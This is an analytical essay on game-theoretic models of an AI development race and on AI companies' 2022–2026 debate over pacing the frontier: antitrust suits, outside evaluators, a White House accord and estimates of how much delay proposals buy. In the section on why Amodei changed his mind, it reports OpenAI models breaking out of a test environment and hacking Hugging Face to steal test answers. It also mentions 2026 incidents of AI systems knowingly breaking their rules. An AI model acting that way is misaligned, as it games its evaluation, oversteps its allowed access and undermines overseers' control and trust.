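In this game, two sides each own 10 units and decide whether to build powerful AI, which costs 1 unit. If only one side builds it, that side takes the other's 10 units. But if either side builds it, the AI has a probability *d* of destroying everything, including both sides' 10 units. Grace worked through the game with *d* at 0, 0.5 and 1, and the first column of the table gives the general formula.

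| One side's expected payoff | Any *d* | *d* = 0 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 9 − 20*d* | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| The other builds alone | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 − 10*d* | −1 | −6 | −11 |

A side that builds alone gives up 1 to do so, then gains 10 with probability 1 − *d* or loses 10 with probability *d*, for an expected payoff of 9 − 20*d*. The other side loses its 10 whether or not the AI works. If both build, neither can take anything from the other, so each gives up 1 and risks losing 10.

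If the other side abstains, building is better than abstaining when 9 − 20*d* > 0, or *d* < 0.45. If the other side builds, building is better when −1 − 10*d* > −10, or *d* < 0.9. So when the danger *d* is below 0.45, each side should build regardless of what the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.45 and 0.9, each side should match the other, as in an assurance game. Above 0.9, neither should build even if the other does, because the chance that anything survives is too small to make building worthwhile.

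In the middle range, each side's choice depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to the other's restraint. The expected payoff is −10(1 − *p*) for abstaining and *p*(9 − 20*d*) + (1 − *p*)(−1 − 10*d*) for building. Abstaining is at least as good as building when *p* is 0.9/*d* − 1 or more. This threshold falls as the technology becomes more dangerous, so the two sides need less trust in each other. It is 80% when *d* is 0.5, 50% when *d* is 0.6 and 20% when *d* is 0.75.

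Grace calls her numbers "made up", and they are only illustrations. She assumes that a side loses 10 whether its rival conquers it or the AI kills everyone, which heavily favours racing. If each side instead lost 100 when the AI killed everyone, the assurance game would begin at a danger of about 8%, and at a danger of 15% a state would need to be only 50% sure that the other would hold back.

Other changes favour building, such as counting what states earn from AI before anyone reaches AGI. Grace's game leaves these earnings out, but *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, includes them. If building earned 2 units instead of costing 1, each side should build whatever the other did, as long as the danger was below 0.6.

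Grace also made a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety. In one example, AI built with no safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The opponent puts everything into speed, and even if its AI works as intended, there is a 5% chance that the opponent will use it badly. Half of each side's safety work also benefits the other. In the model, a side facing this opponent does best by putting everything into safety and letting the opponent win, even though the situation seems to call for racing.

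A rough calculation shows why. If half the safety work halves the risk, conceding the race lowers the chance of an AI failure from 14% to 7%. It also raises the opponent's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, but with a 5% chance of misuse, that adds only about 2.5 percentage points of risk. The result depends on the opponent using the safety work. If less than about a fifth of it carried over, racing would be better.

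### When teams know who is ahead

Real developers can also go faster by taking fewer precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race between teams that make this trade. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds AI first, and its safety level is the probability that the AI causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. Here *e* measures enmity, and when it is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

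The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*, when no team knows any team's skill, when each team knows only its own, and when every team knows everyone's.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum skill (*μ*) | Know nothing | Know their own skill | Know everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
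| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is always safest when no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. In the first row, two bitter rivals in this position take every precaution, because cutting corners would raise their chance of winning too little to justify the risk. Once each team knows its own skill, weak teams cut corners to compensate.

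When every team's skill is public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. The second team can overtake by accepting more risk, and it has an incentive to do so until the leader's safety falls to the lead divided by *e*. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

In the model, less enmity and a higher maximum skill always reduce the danger, the latter because cutting corners then matters less. Adding teams usually increases the danger. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real teams knew almost nothing, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. That is less true now that companies can test one another's released models.

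The result is a reason to design inspections that reveal as little as possible about each side's progress. It is not an argument against inspections themselves, because the teams in the model cannot agree to stop, and they learn who is ahead rather than whether anyone is keeping a promise.

### A model of a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues adapted this kind of model to ask when two states would both pause work on superintelligence. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

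Their model has four variables: the gap in capability between the two states, the size of the winner's advantage, uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and the harm from losing control of it. They measure that harm, *C*, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. Each state either pauses, which removes the danger, or races. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe.

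Two states developing advanced AI face four possible outcomes. In "Preemption", both race because they fear losing the race more than they fear catastrophe. In "Trust", each would pause if it expected the other to, as in an assurance game. In "Safe Harmony", both pause because they fear catastrophe so much. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the state behind it races to catch up.

The next table applies their formulas to two equally capable states. It shows how high *C* must be before a state prefers to pause.

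| Assumptions | If the other pauses | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty (0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty (0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (0.7 instead of 1), low uncertainty (0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if *C* is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, the outcome depends on how much each state trusts the other to pause. A state that puts *C* at 2 must be about 79% sure that the other will pause before it will do so itself, while one that puts *C* at 5 needs to be only about 20% sure.

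Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% risk by judgement, after looking at surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale, but those answers concern advanced AI in general, not the extra danger from racing. The first figure in the table would rise from 1.6 to 2.9 if racing carried a 5% risk, and fall to 0.6 if it carried a 30% risk. The assumption that a pause removes all the danger also favours a moratorium.

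Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited" but may be growing as governments and the public take the danger more seriously. They cite open letters from scientists, opinion polls, and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries acknowledged the risk of catastrophe. They also cite the safety institutes that several governments then set up.

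Most of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and a government can set up an institute without giving up any lead in AI. American policy has since moved the other way. Rendall and colleagues note that in early 2025 the Trump administration targeted most federal employees working on AI, including AI safety, for dismissal.

### Whether the reasons for racing count against it

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They think both assumptions make racing more dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the other side's data centres first, hoping to keep the war limited. An AI that could defeat great powers' armies would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. And the few people in charge of it would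 have as much power over their own country as over foreign ones, so racing is a poor way to protect democracy.

They conclude that the race is an assurance game, and illustrate it with payoffs in which a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will too.

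But they also describe a state that sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the state doesn't. The state considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so it builds. This is also an assurance game, but the state would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. Diplomats can produce 11% confidence much more easily than 90%.

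Their argument depends on states wanting only security. In Grace's game, a state that gained nothing from taking the other's 10 would get −1 − 10*d* by building alone, which is below 0 however small the danger. It would never be in a prisoner's dilemma, but at a danger of 10% it would still need to be 80% sure that the other state would hold back before doing so itself. A state that wants dominance for its own sake could be in a prisoner's dilemma whenever the danger is low.

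In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game by revising its payoffs. They start with payoffs of 3 for joint restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for racing together and 0 for restraining alone. They then lower racing together to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, lower racing alone to 3 because the winner may not gain dominance, and raise joint restraint to 5 because cooperation has further benefits. With the revised payoffs, a state does better by restraining if it thinks the other state is more than one-third likely to restrain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size.

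The last change decides the result, because without it a state never does worse by racing. A sceptic could object that this change assumes cooperation will succeed, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have reached an assurance game without it. A state that races alone also risks catastrophe, yet they apply that risk only to racing together. Subtracting 1 from the lone racer's payoff as well would lower it to 2, below the original 3 for joint restraint.

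They also dispute that technical work can make a race safe. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability. A test that reveals a danger is also of little use if the developer won't stop. Defenders of racing reply that researchers need the most advanced systems to learn how to control them, so slowing AI also slows safety research. This is a fair point about technical work but applies less to laws and international agreements, which take time however capable AI becomes.

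Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a large lead can give up some of it to work on safety. Armstrong's model partly supports this, since a leader far enough ahead takes every precaution. But in that model the lead comes from skill, and a country that got ahead by skipping precautions would already have taken the risk. Rendall and colleagues add that China might attack before the United States secured its lead, and that an American government might not choose to use the lead for safety.

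*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by RAND, presents a separate series of models. In these models too, adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

### Whether winning would bring dominance

All these models require a value for the prize. People who expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage usually expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI so quickly that a lead of months becomes overwhelming. The winner might then escape nuclear retaliation by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a defence that no missile could penetrate.

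Katzke and Futerman think this requires a sudden leap in military power. If the advantage grew slowly, rivals could see it coming and either keep up or interfere. The advantage also has to defeat nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that states could thwart attempts to do so with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

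Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single improvement in AI would be enough. The leader might need to be many steps ahead, and its rivals could steal its models, train their own systems on its models' answers, or sabotage its data centres. In 2025 they rated AI companies' security at about the second or third of five levels, of which only the fifth would reliably stop the most determined states. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, which factories have to build. Lawfare adds that the word "race" suggests a finish line that AI doesn't have, and that new weapons have usually spread quickly to other countries able to make them.

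These are strong reasons to doubt a lasting monopoly, but they don't rule out a brief advantage that a state could use before others caught up. Theft and sabotage may also become harder if AI improves computer security. But even a modest reduction in the prize lowers the level of danger at which the assurance game begins. If a lone builder in Grace's game could take only 5 of the other's 10, that level would fall from 45% to about 27%.

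A larger prize also tends to bring greater danger. A sudden leap in AI capabilities would give the winner the greatest advantage, but it would also leave the least time to find out whether anyone could control the result, and if control failed, no state would have the advantage. Someone who raises their estimate of the prize because they expect an intelligence explosion should therefore usually raise their estimate of the danger too.

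### The danger, the gap and what leaders believe

People disagree about the danger more than about anything else in these models. ITIF says many of the worst risks "remain speculative". In 2022 Grace reported that the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%. With her original payoffs, that is well within the range where each side should build whatever the other does. At a 10% chance of extinction, the game becomes an assurance game only if extinction is more than eight times as bad as conquest, and at 5% only if it is more than seventeen times as bad. Many people would accept those ratios, but a government that treats defeat as the end of the nation may not.

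Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. Rendall and colleagues point to incidents in 2026 in which AI systems knowingly broke the rules meant to constrain them. These incidents make it harder to dismiss the problem of control as speculation, but they don't establish how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence.

A wide gap between the two countries can make the follower less willing than the leader to accept a joint pause. This happens in the model by Roussel and colleagues when the winner takes everything, uncertainty is low, and the leader would win 88% of the time whether both states raced or both paused. The leader would then accept a joint pause however little it feared catastrophe, but the follower would accept only if *C* were above 3.6, compared with 1.6 for equal rivals. In their formulas, a pause makes superintelligence safe but doesn't stop one side from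 winning it, so the follower still expects to lose. If an agreement halved the winner's advantage, for example by sharing the benefits, the follower's threshold would fall to about 1.3.

In practice, the two sides may not know how large the gap is. Inspectors can count missiles, but tests of AI capability are imprecise, and Rendall and colleagues expect governments to reach different conclusions about who is ahead. American officials misjudged their lead in atomic weapons by many years, and that lead was probably easier to estimate than a lead in AI.

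The models also assume that both players know how great the danger is, but real leaders act on their beliefs, which may differ. Suppose American leaders put *d* at 0.6 in Grace's game and Chinese leaders put it at 0.3. China should then build whatever the United States does, and the United States, if it knows this, should build too. One government's alarm is therefore not enough to prevent a race. If both governments came to put *d* at 0.6, joint restraint would become stable without any change in the technology.

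President Trump's public statements suggest that he thinks the danger is small, or at least that the prize is large. In September 2026 he declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States would stay ahead of China. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that his administration cares whether superintelligence would be under control. If they are right, the administration sees itself in a prisoner's dilemma, and a model with a higher estimate of the danger won't predict what it does.

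Chinese intentions are harder to judge. Roussel and colleagues quote an AEI writer who pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Rendall and colleagues reply that China's government does not appear, at least in public, to be racing for superintelligence, and that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the atomic bomb. They note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which a country in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. Alibaba's plans don't establish what China's government intends, and a secret programme could exist without public signs of one.

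Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. They think no government is in that situation, because each side's decision affects the other's. If American leaders wrongly conclude that China is racing and speed up in response, Chinese leaders will have a good reason to start racing.

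## AI companies and the proposal to slow down, 2022 to 2026

A handful of American companies build most of the world's strongest AI models, so a slowdown could start with far fewer people than a treaty needs. In 2022 hardly anyone was asking them to slow down. By the autumn of 2026 several of the companies' chief executives had publicly backed slower progress, but their companies were still developing more capable models.

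### Why the idea had so few supporters in 2022

When Grace tested the case for racing in 2022, she also described how people who feared extinction from AI had come to ignore the option of slowing it down. They had spent a decade and a half trying to work out how to make a superhuman AI safe. Even when that proved very hard, they didn't turn to slowing AI, because coordinating so many people seemed absurdly ambitious. Grace thought they were applying a double standard, since they responded to technical obstacles by trying harder but treated obstacles to coordination as a reason to drop the subject. She wrote that if Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field, had taken the same attitude to technical work, he would have given up in 2005.

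Grace had heard many other reasons. Some expected a slowdown to hold back only the most careful companies, or to turn friends in AI research into enemies. Some hoped that advanced AI would arrive in time to save their generation from ageing and disease. Others didn't want to look like Luddites, or associated slowing AI with sabotage. Several of these are reasons to dislike a slowdown rather than to think it impossible. Grace was describing her own circle, and she warned that people in Washington might see things differently.

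She listed several valuable technologies that people have held back, as evidence against the belief that nobody can stop such technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning. Nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering have all advanced more slowly than they could have.

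These examples show that people don't build everything that would be profitable. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a country that delays a vaccine doesn't have to fear being conquered by a rival that develops it first. The strep A ban also shows that caution can lead to deaths. But Grace noticed that countries with very different cultures had often settled on similar limits without any explicit agreement, so some coordination doesn't need a treaty. She guessed, while admitting that she had little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs to prioritise the danger would produce "a decent slow-down".

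### From the 2023 letter to the chief executives

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company the same year. No lab paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the legal researcher Felstead (2026) says this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow.

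Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have used the extra time well. He argued that the models of that period couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If other company heads agreed, the letter failed because they saw little benefit in a pause, and more trust would not have helped.

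That is a reasonable argument about technical research, but people could have used the time to work on ways to verify a slowdown, which were still missing three years later.

The company heads publicly accepted that AI might be extremely dangerous. In May 2023 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but none of them proposed to stop developing AI.

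In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, along with public figures from the American left and right, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. Neither appeal included a way for companies to check on one another.

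In *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026), Grace asked what made coordinating a pause so hard. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all said that AI posed a huge and imminent risk. They were rich, powerful and unusually good at getting difficult things done. If they decided together to pause, she asked, did anyone think they couldn't work out verification or get China's leader to take their call? She suspected that they weren't trying very hard.

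In June, Anthropic's research institute said the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If the company means this, it is in an assurance game.

In July, employees of competing companies followed with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually gathered 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without halting all development. The signatories said the world lacked the tools to do this and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy specialist who had talked to many of them as saying "they don't want a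 pause".

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. A researcher at OpenAI who privately wanted slower progress might have assumed that researchers at Anthropic did not, and the list of names would have corrected that assumption. But the list did not show what the signatories' employers would do.

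Amodei published his September essay about six weeks later. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that the governments of those countries seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Hassabis also backed the call. All four people in Grace's question now supported some kind of slowdown.

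### Whether fear or hope changed first

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, both about danger. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

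Neither reason has to do with a slowdown becoming easier to arrange. The employees had just said that the necessary tools did not exist, and Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators at the same time as the essay appeared. In Amodei's account, at least, the search for ways to coordinate followed evidence of danger.

Three of the four had signed the statement on extinction in 2023, so a general belief in the danger had not been enough. By 2026 the danger was more specific, because a break-in had happened and people inside the companies could see AI speeding up their research.

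Supporters had also begun asking for less. The 2023 letter called for a six-month halt, while Amodei's version of pacing lets training continue as long as companies take enough time to make their models safe. A modest slowdown seems more achievable than a halt, so the new support does not show that company heads had become more hopeful about a pause.

They may also have had reasons they did not mention. Nolan reports that in the two months before the employees' statement, the Trump administration had restricted some new models and released others selectively, with few clear rules. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. Companies facing such orders have good reason to ask for more predictable ones. The orders also weaken the claim that nobody can slow AI companies down, although they affected access to finished models, not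 research on new ones.

### What each group stood to gain or lose

Employees risked little by signing, because they were asking the government, not their employers, to act. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 people listed on the first day were anonymous. Nearly half of the 1,134 worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive had also signed, so the industry was less united than the range of employers suggests.

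Staff can influence companies by choosing where to work. In November, Amodei (2026) described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few such messages, he wrote, the other companies became much more interested in the practice, an effect he calls a "race to the top". The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. This pressure probably works best for practices that take little money or time, because a company that fell a year behind would lose customers and perhaps the recruits too.

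Executives' incentives to support a slowdown depend on whether their company is ahead. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down. Suppose a company has a six-month lead. If every company stops for a year, it keeps its lead, but if it stops alone, it ends up six months behind. A leading company's support for a joint slowdown is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, because the company might benefit from one. A delay that a company imposes only on itself is better evidence, provided the company loses something by it. Support from companies that are behind is harder to attribute to self-interest, unless they expect no slowdown to follow.

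Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, the day Amodei announced a delay in training the company's next model, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). The shares had fallen below their original sale price of $83 the week before, so part of the rise may have been a recovery. Investors may also have considered the delay too short to matter.

Slower progress would also harm people who have no say in the decision. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as he expects, each year of delay will result in many deaths. Grace answers that companies could go on developing narrower AI for medicine. She doubts that giving up the most dangerous systems for a while would mean giving up most of the benefits, but she notes that others disagree.

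### Antitrust law and agreements between companies

American law deliberately makes it hard for competitors to coordinate. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they ordinarily condemn an agreement to limit output without considering any justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

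Felstead points out that firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating would make a pause work, but would also help prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement. Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help them. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

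The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work on it and other developers should stop work on similar models. The table lists their four versions of this proposal alongside Felstead's view of the risk.

| Version | Why a developer would pause | Antitrust risk |
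|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because the companies have not agreed to anything |
| Joint agreement | A promise to the other developers | High, because it openly limits output |
| Shared auditor | A separate contract with the same auditor | Lower than for a joint agreement, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Legal requirement | The law | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

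A voluntary slowdown carries the least legal risk, but it leaves each company guessing what the others will do. Only a law would remove both the legal risk and the uncertainty.

The companies were soon sued under antitrust law. Amodei had written that they would need a narrow antitrust waiver to discuss some safety matters. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They say that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The Associated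 Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the alleged harm, which is that products improve more slowly for paying subscribers.

The suit may well fail, since executives who each favour a slowdown have not necessarily agreed to one. But the plaintiffs want triple damages, and that threat alone gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives quiet. In an assurance game, their silence makes a slowdown harder to coordinate, because each company has more reason to hold back when its rivals say openly that they would too.

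The companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to gain protection from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

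Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies often ask for rules that burden smaller rivals. Critics call this a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Amodei's November proposals only partly fit that description. Mowshowitz quotes passages in which Amodei says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that a company that obeys the new rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company looking for legal shelter would normally ask for the opposite. Still, large companies can afford tests and audits more easily than small ones, so the rules could protect the leaders even if nobody intended it.

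Companies may also be exaggerating how much the law prevents. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) debated in November whether existing law already covers such work. But legal uncertainty can still hinder even fairly harmless projects. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warned that fear of an investigation might deter companies from testing models together or sharing safety information.

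### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

Anthropic could let in outside evaluators without anyone else's agreement. Under Amodei's plan, each company gives a team from an independent organisation, such as the research group METR, roughly the same access as its employees. The team checks whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines both the finished models and how they are trained. Amodei compares these teams to the officials bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

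Evaluators inside AI companies matter because outsiders cannot see most of what a slowdown would restrict. If a company promises not to use its newest model for research, nobody can check this by testing the models it sells. An evaluator inside the company could check, and could confirm that the company is keeping its promise without telling rivals how far ahead it is. In some models of technology races, sharing that information would make the race more dangerous.

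The comparison with banks is imperfect because a bank supervisor has legal powers and the bank cannot send the supervisor away, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and could presumably withdraw the invitation. Rivals have more reason to rely on an evaluator's report that the company could not have prevented. In November Amodei asked for a law requiring every leading AI company to admit evaluators.

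On 29 September 2026 President Trump brought the heads of the technology companies to the White House to sign an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed the accord, which is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including independent audits, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding. Amodei thinks the accord encourages steps similar to his own proposal for evaluators.

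These measures concern how companies check their systems, and a company could follow them all without slowing down. The administration did not want a slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported the vice president as saying that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

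The accord could still help a future government that wants to limit the pace of AI development. If companies get used to outside audits, that government will have trained auditors and agreed procedures to build on. Until then, nobody is obliged to punish a company that breaks its commitments.

### How much time the measures would buy

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

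The first three rows of the table come from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects. The next two rows come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the last comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
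|---|---|---|
| Pretraining one model six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI that can do all AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | AI that can do all AI research | About 2 months |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| Limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing power | Very rapid AI-driven progress | About a year |

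The six-week delay achieves little because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, but even a delay several times longer would be short. The waiting periods achieve more because they apply to every new model, though researchers can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. The estimates are also less independent than they seem, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model and Larsen and Dean belong to that group.

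Amodei had written in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the proposals to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 85 km/h. Calling the delay tiny is fair, but a first attempt may be worth more than the days it gains. Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait partly because it gives a company practice in slowing down.

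The forecasters have suggested stronger rules. In August Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for the US government, which they think could start pacing American companies with almost no preparation:

- **A temporary halt.** Companies could, for example, have to spend all their computing power on running existing models for customers.
- **Minimum shares of computing power.** Companies might have to spend 70% on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which would leave 5% for everything else.
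- **Older models for research.** Companies could use a model to automate AI research only if they had finished training it perhaps nine months earlier.
- **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government might require it to stay below a 1% chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe per month.

Lifland and colleagues consider the limit on risk the best option in principle, but the hardest to carry out well. Their example limit of 1% a month is also very permissive, because a company that stayed at that level for a year would run an 11% risk of catastrophe.

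Shares of computing power are much easier to measure than risk. Under the later proposal by Larsen and Dean, companies would disclose how they use their computers, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. In one of their examples, research on new capabilities falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. Customers would get more use out of existing models and wait longer for better ones.

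OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different limit, on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed level until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but think companies could cheat. A company might train a very capable model that never used the letter Z, for example. The model would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit.

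Amodei still rejects a complete stop. In November he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns feasibility. In June his company, Anthropic, had said it expected to slow down or pause if others verifiably did. The two positions are consistent if Amodei thinks the others never will, but in that case the June statement committed Anthropic to very little.

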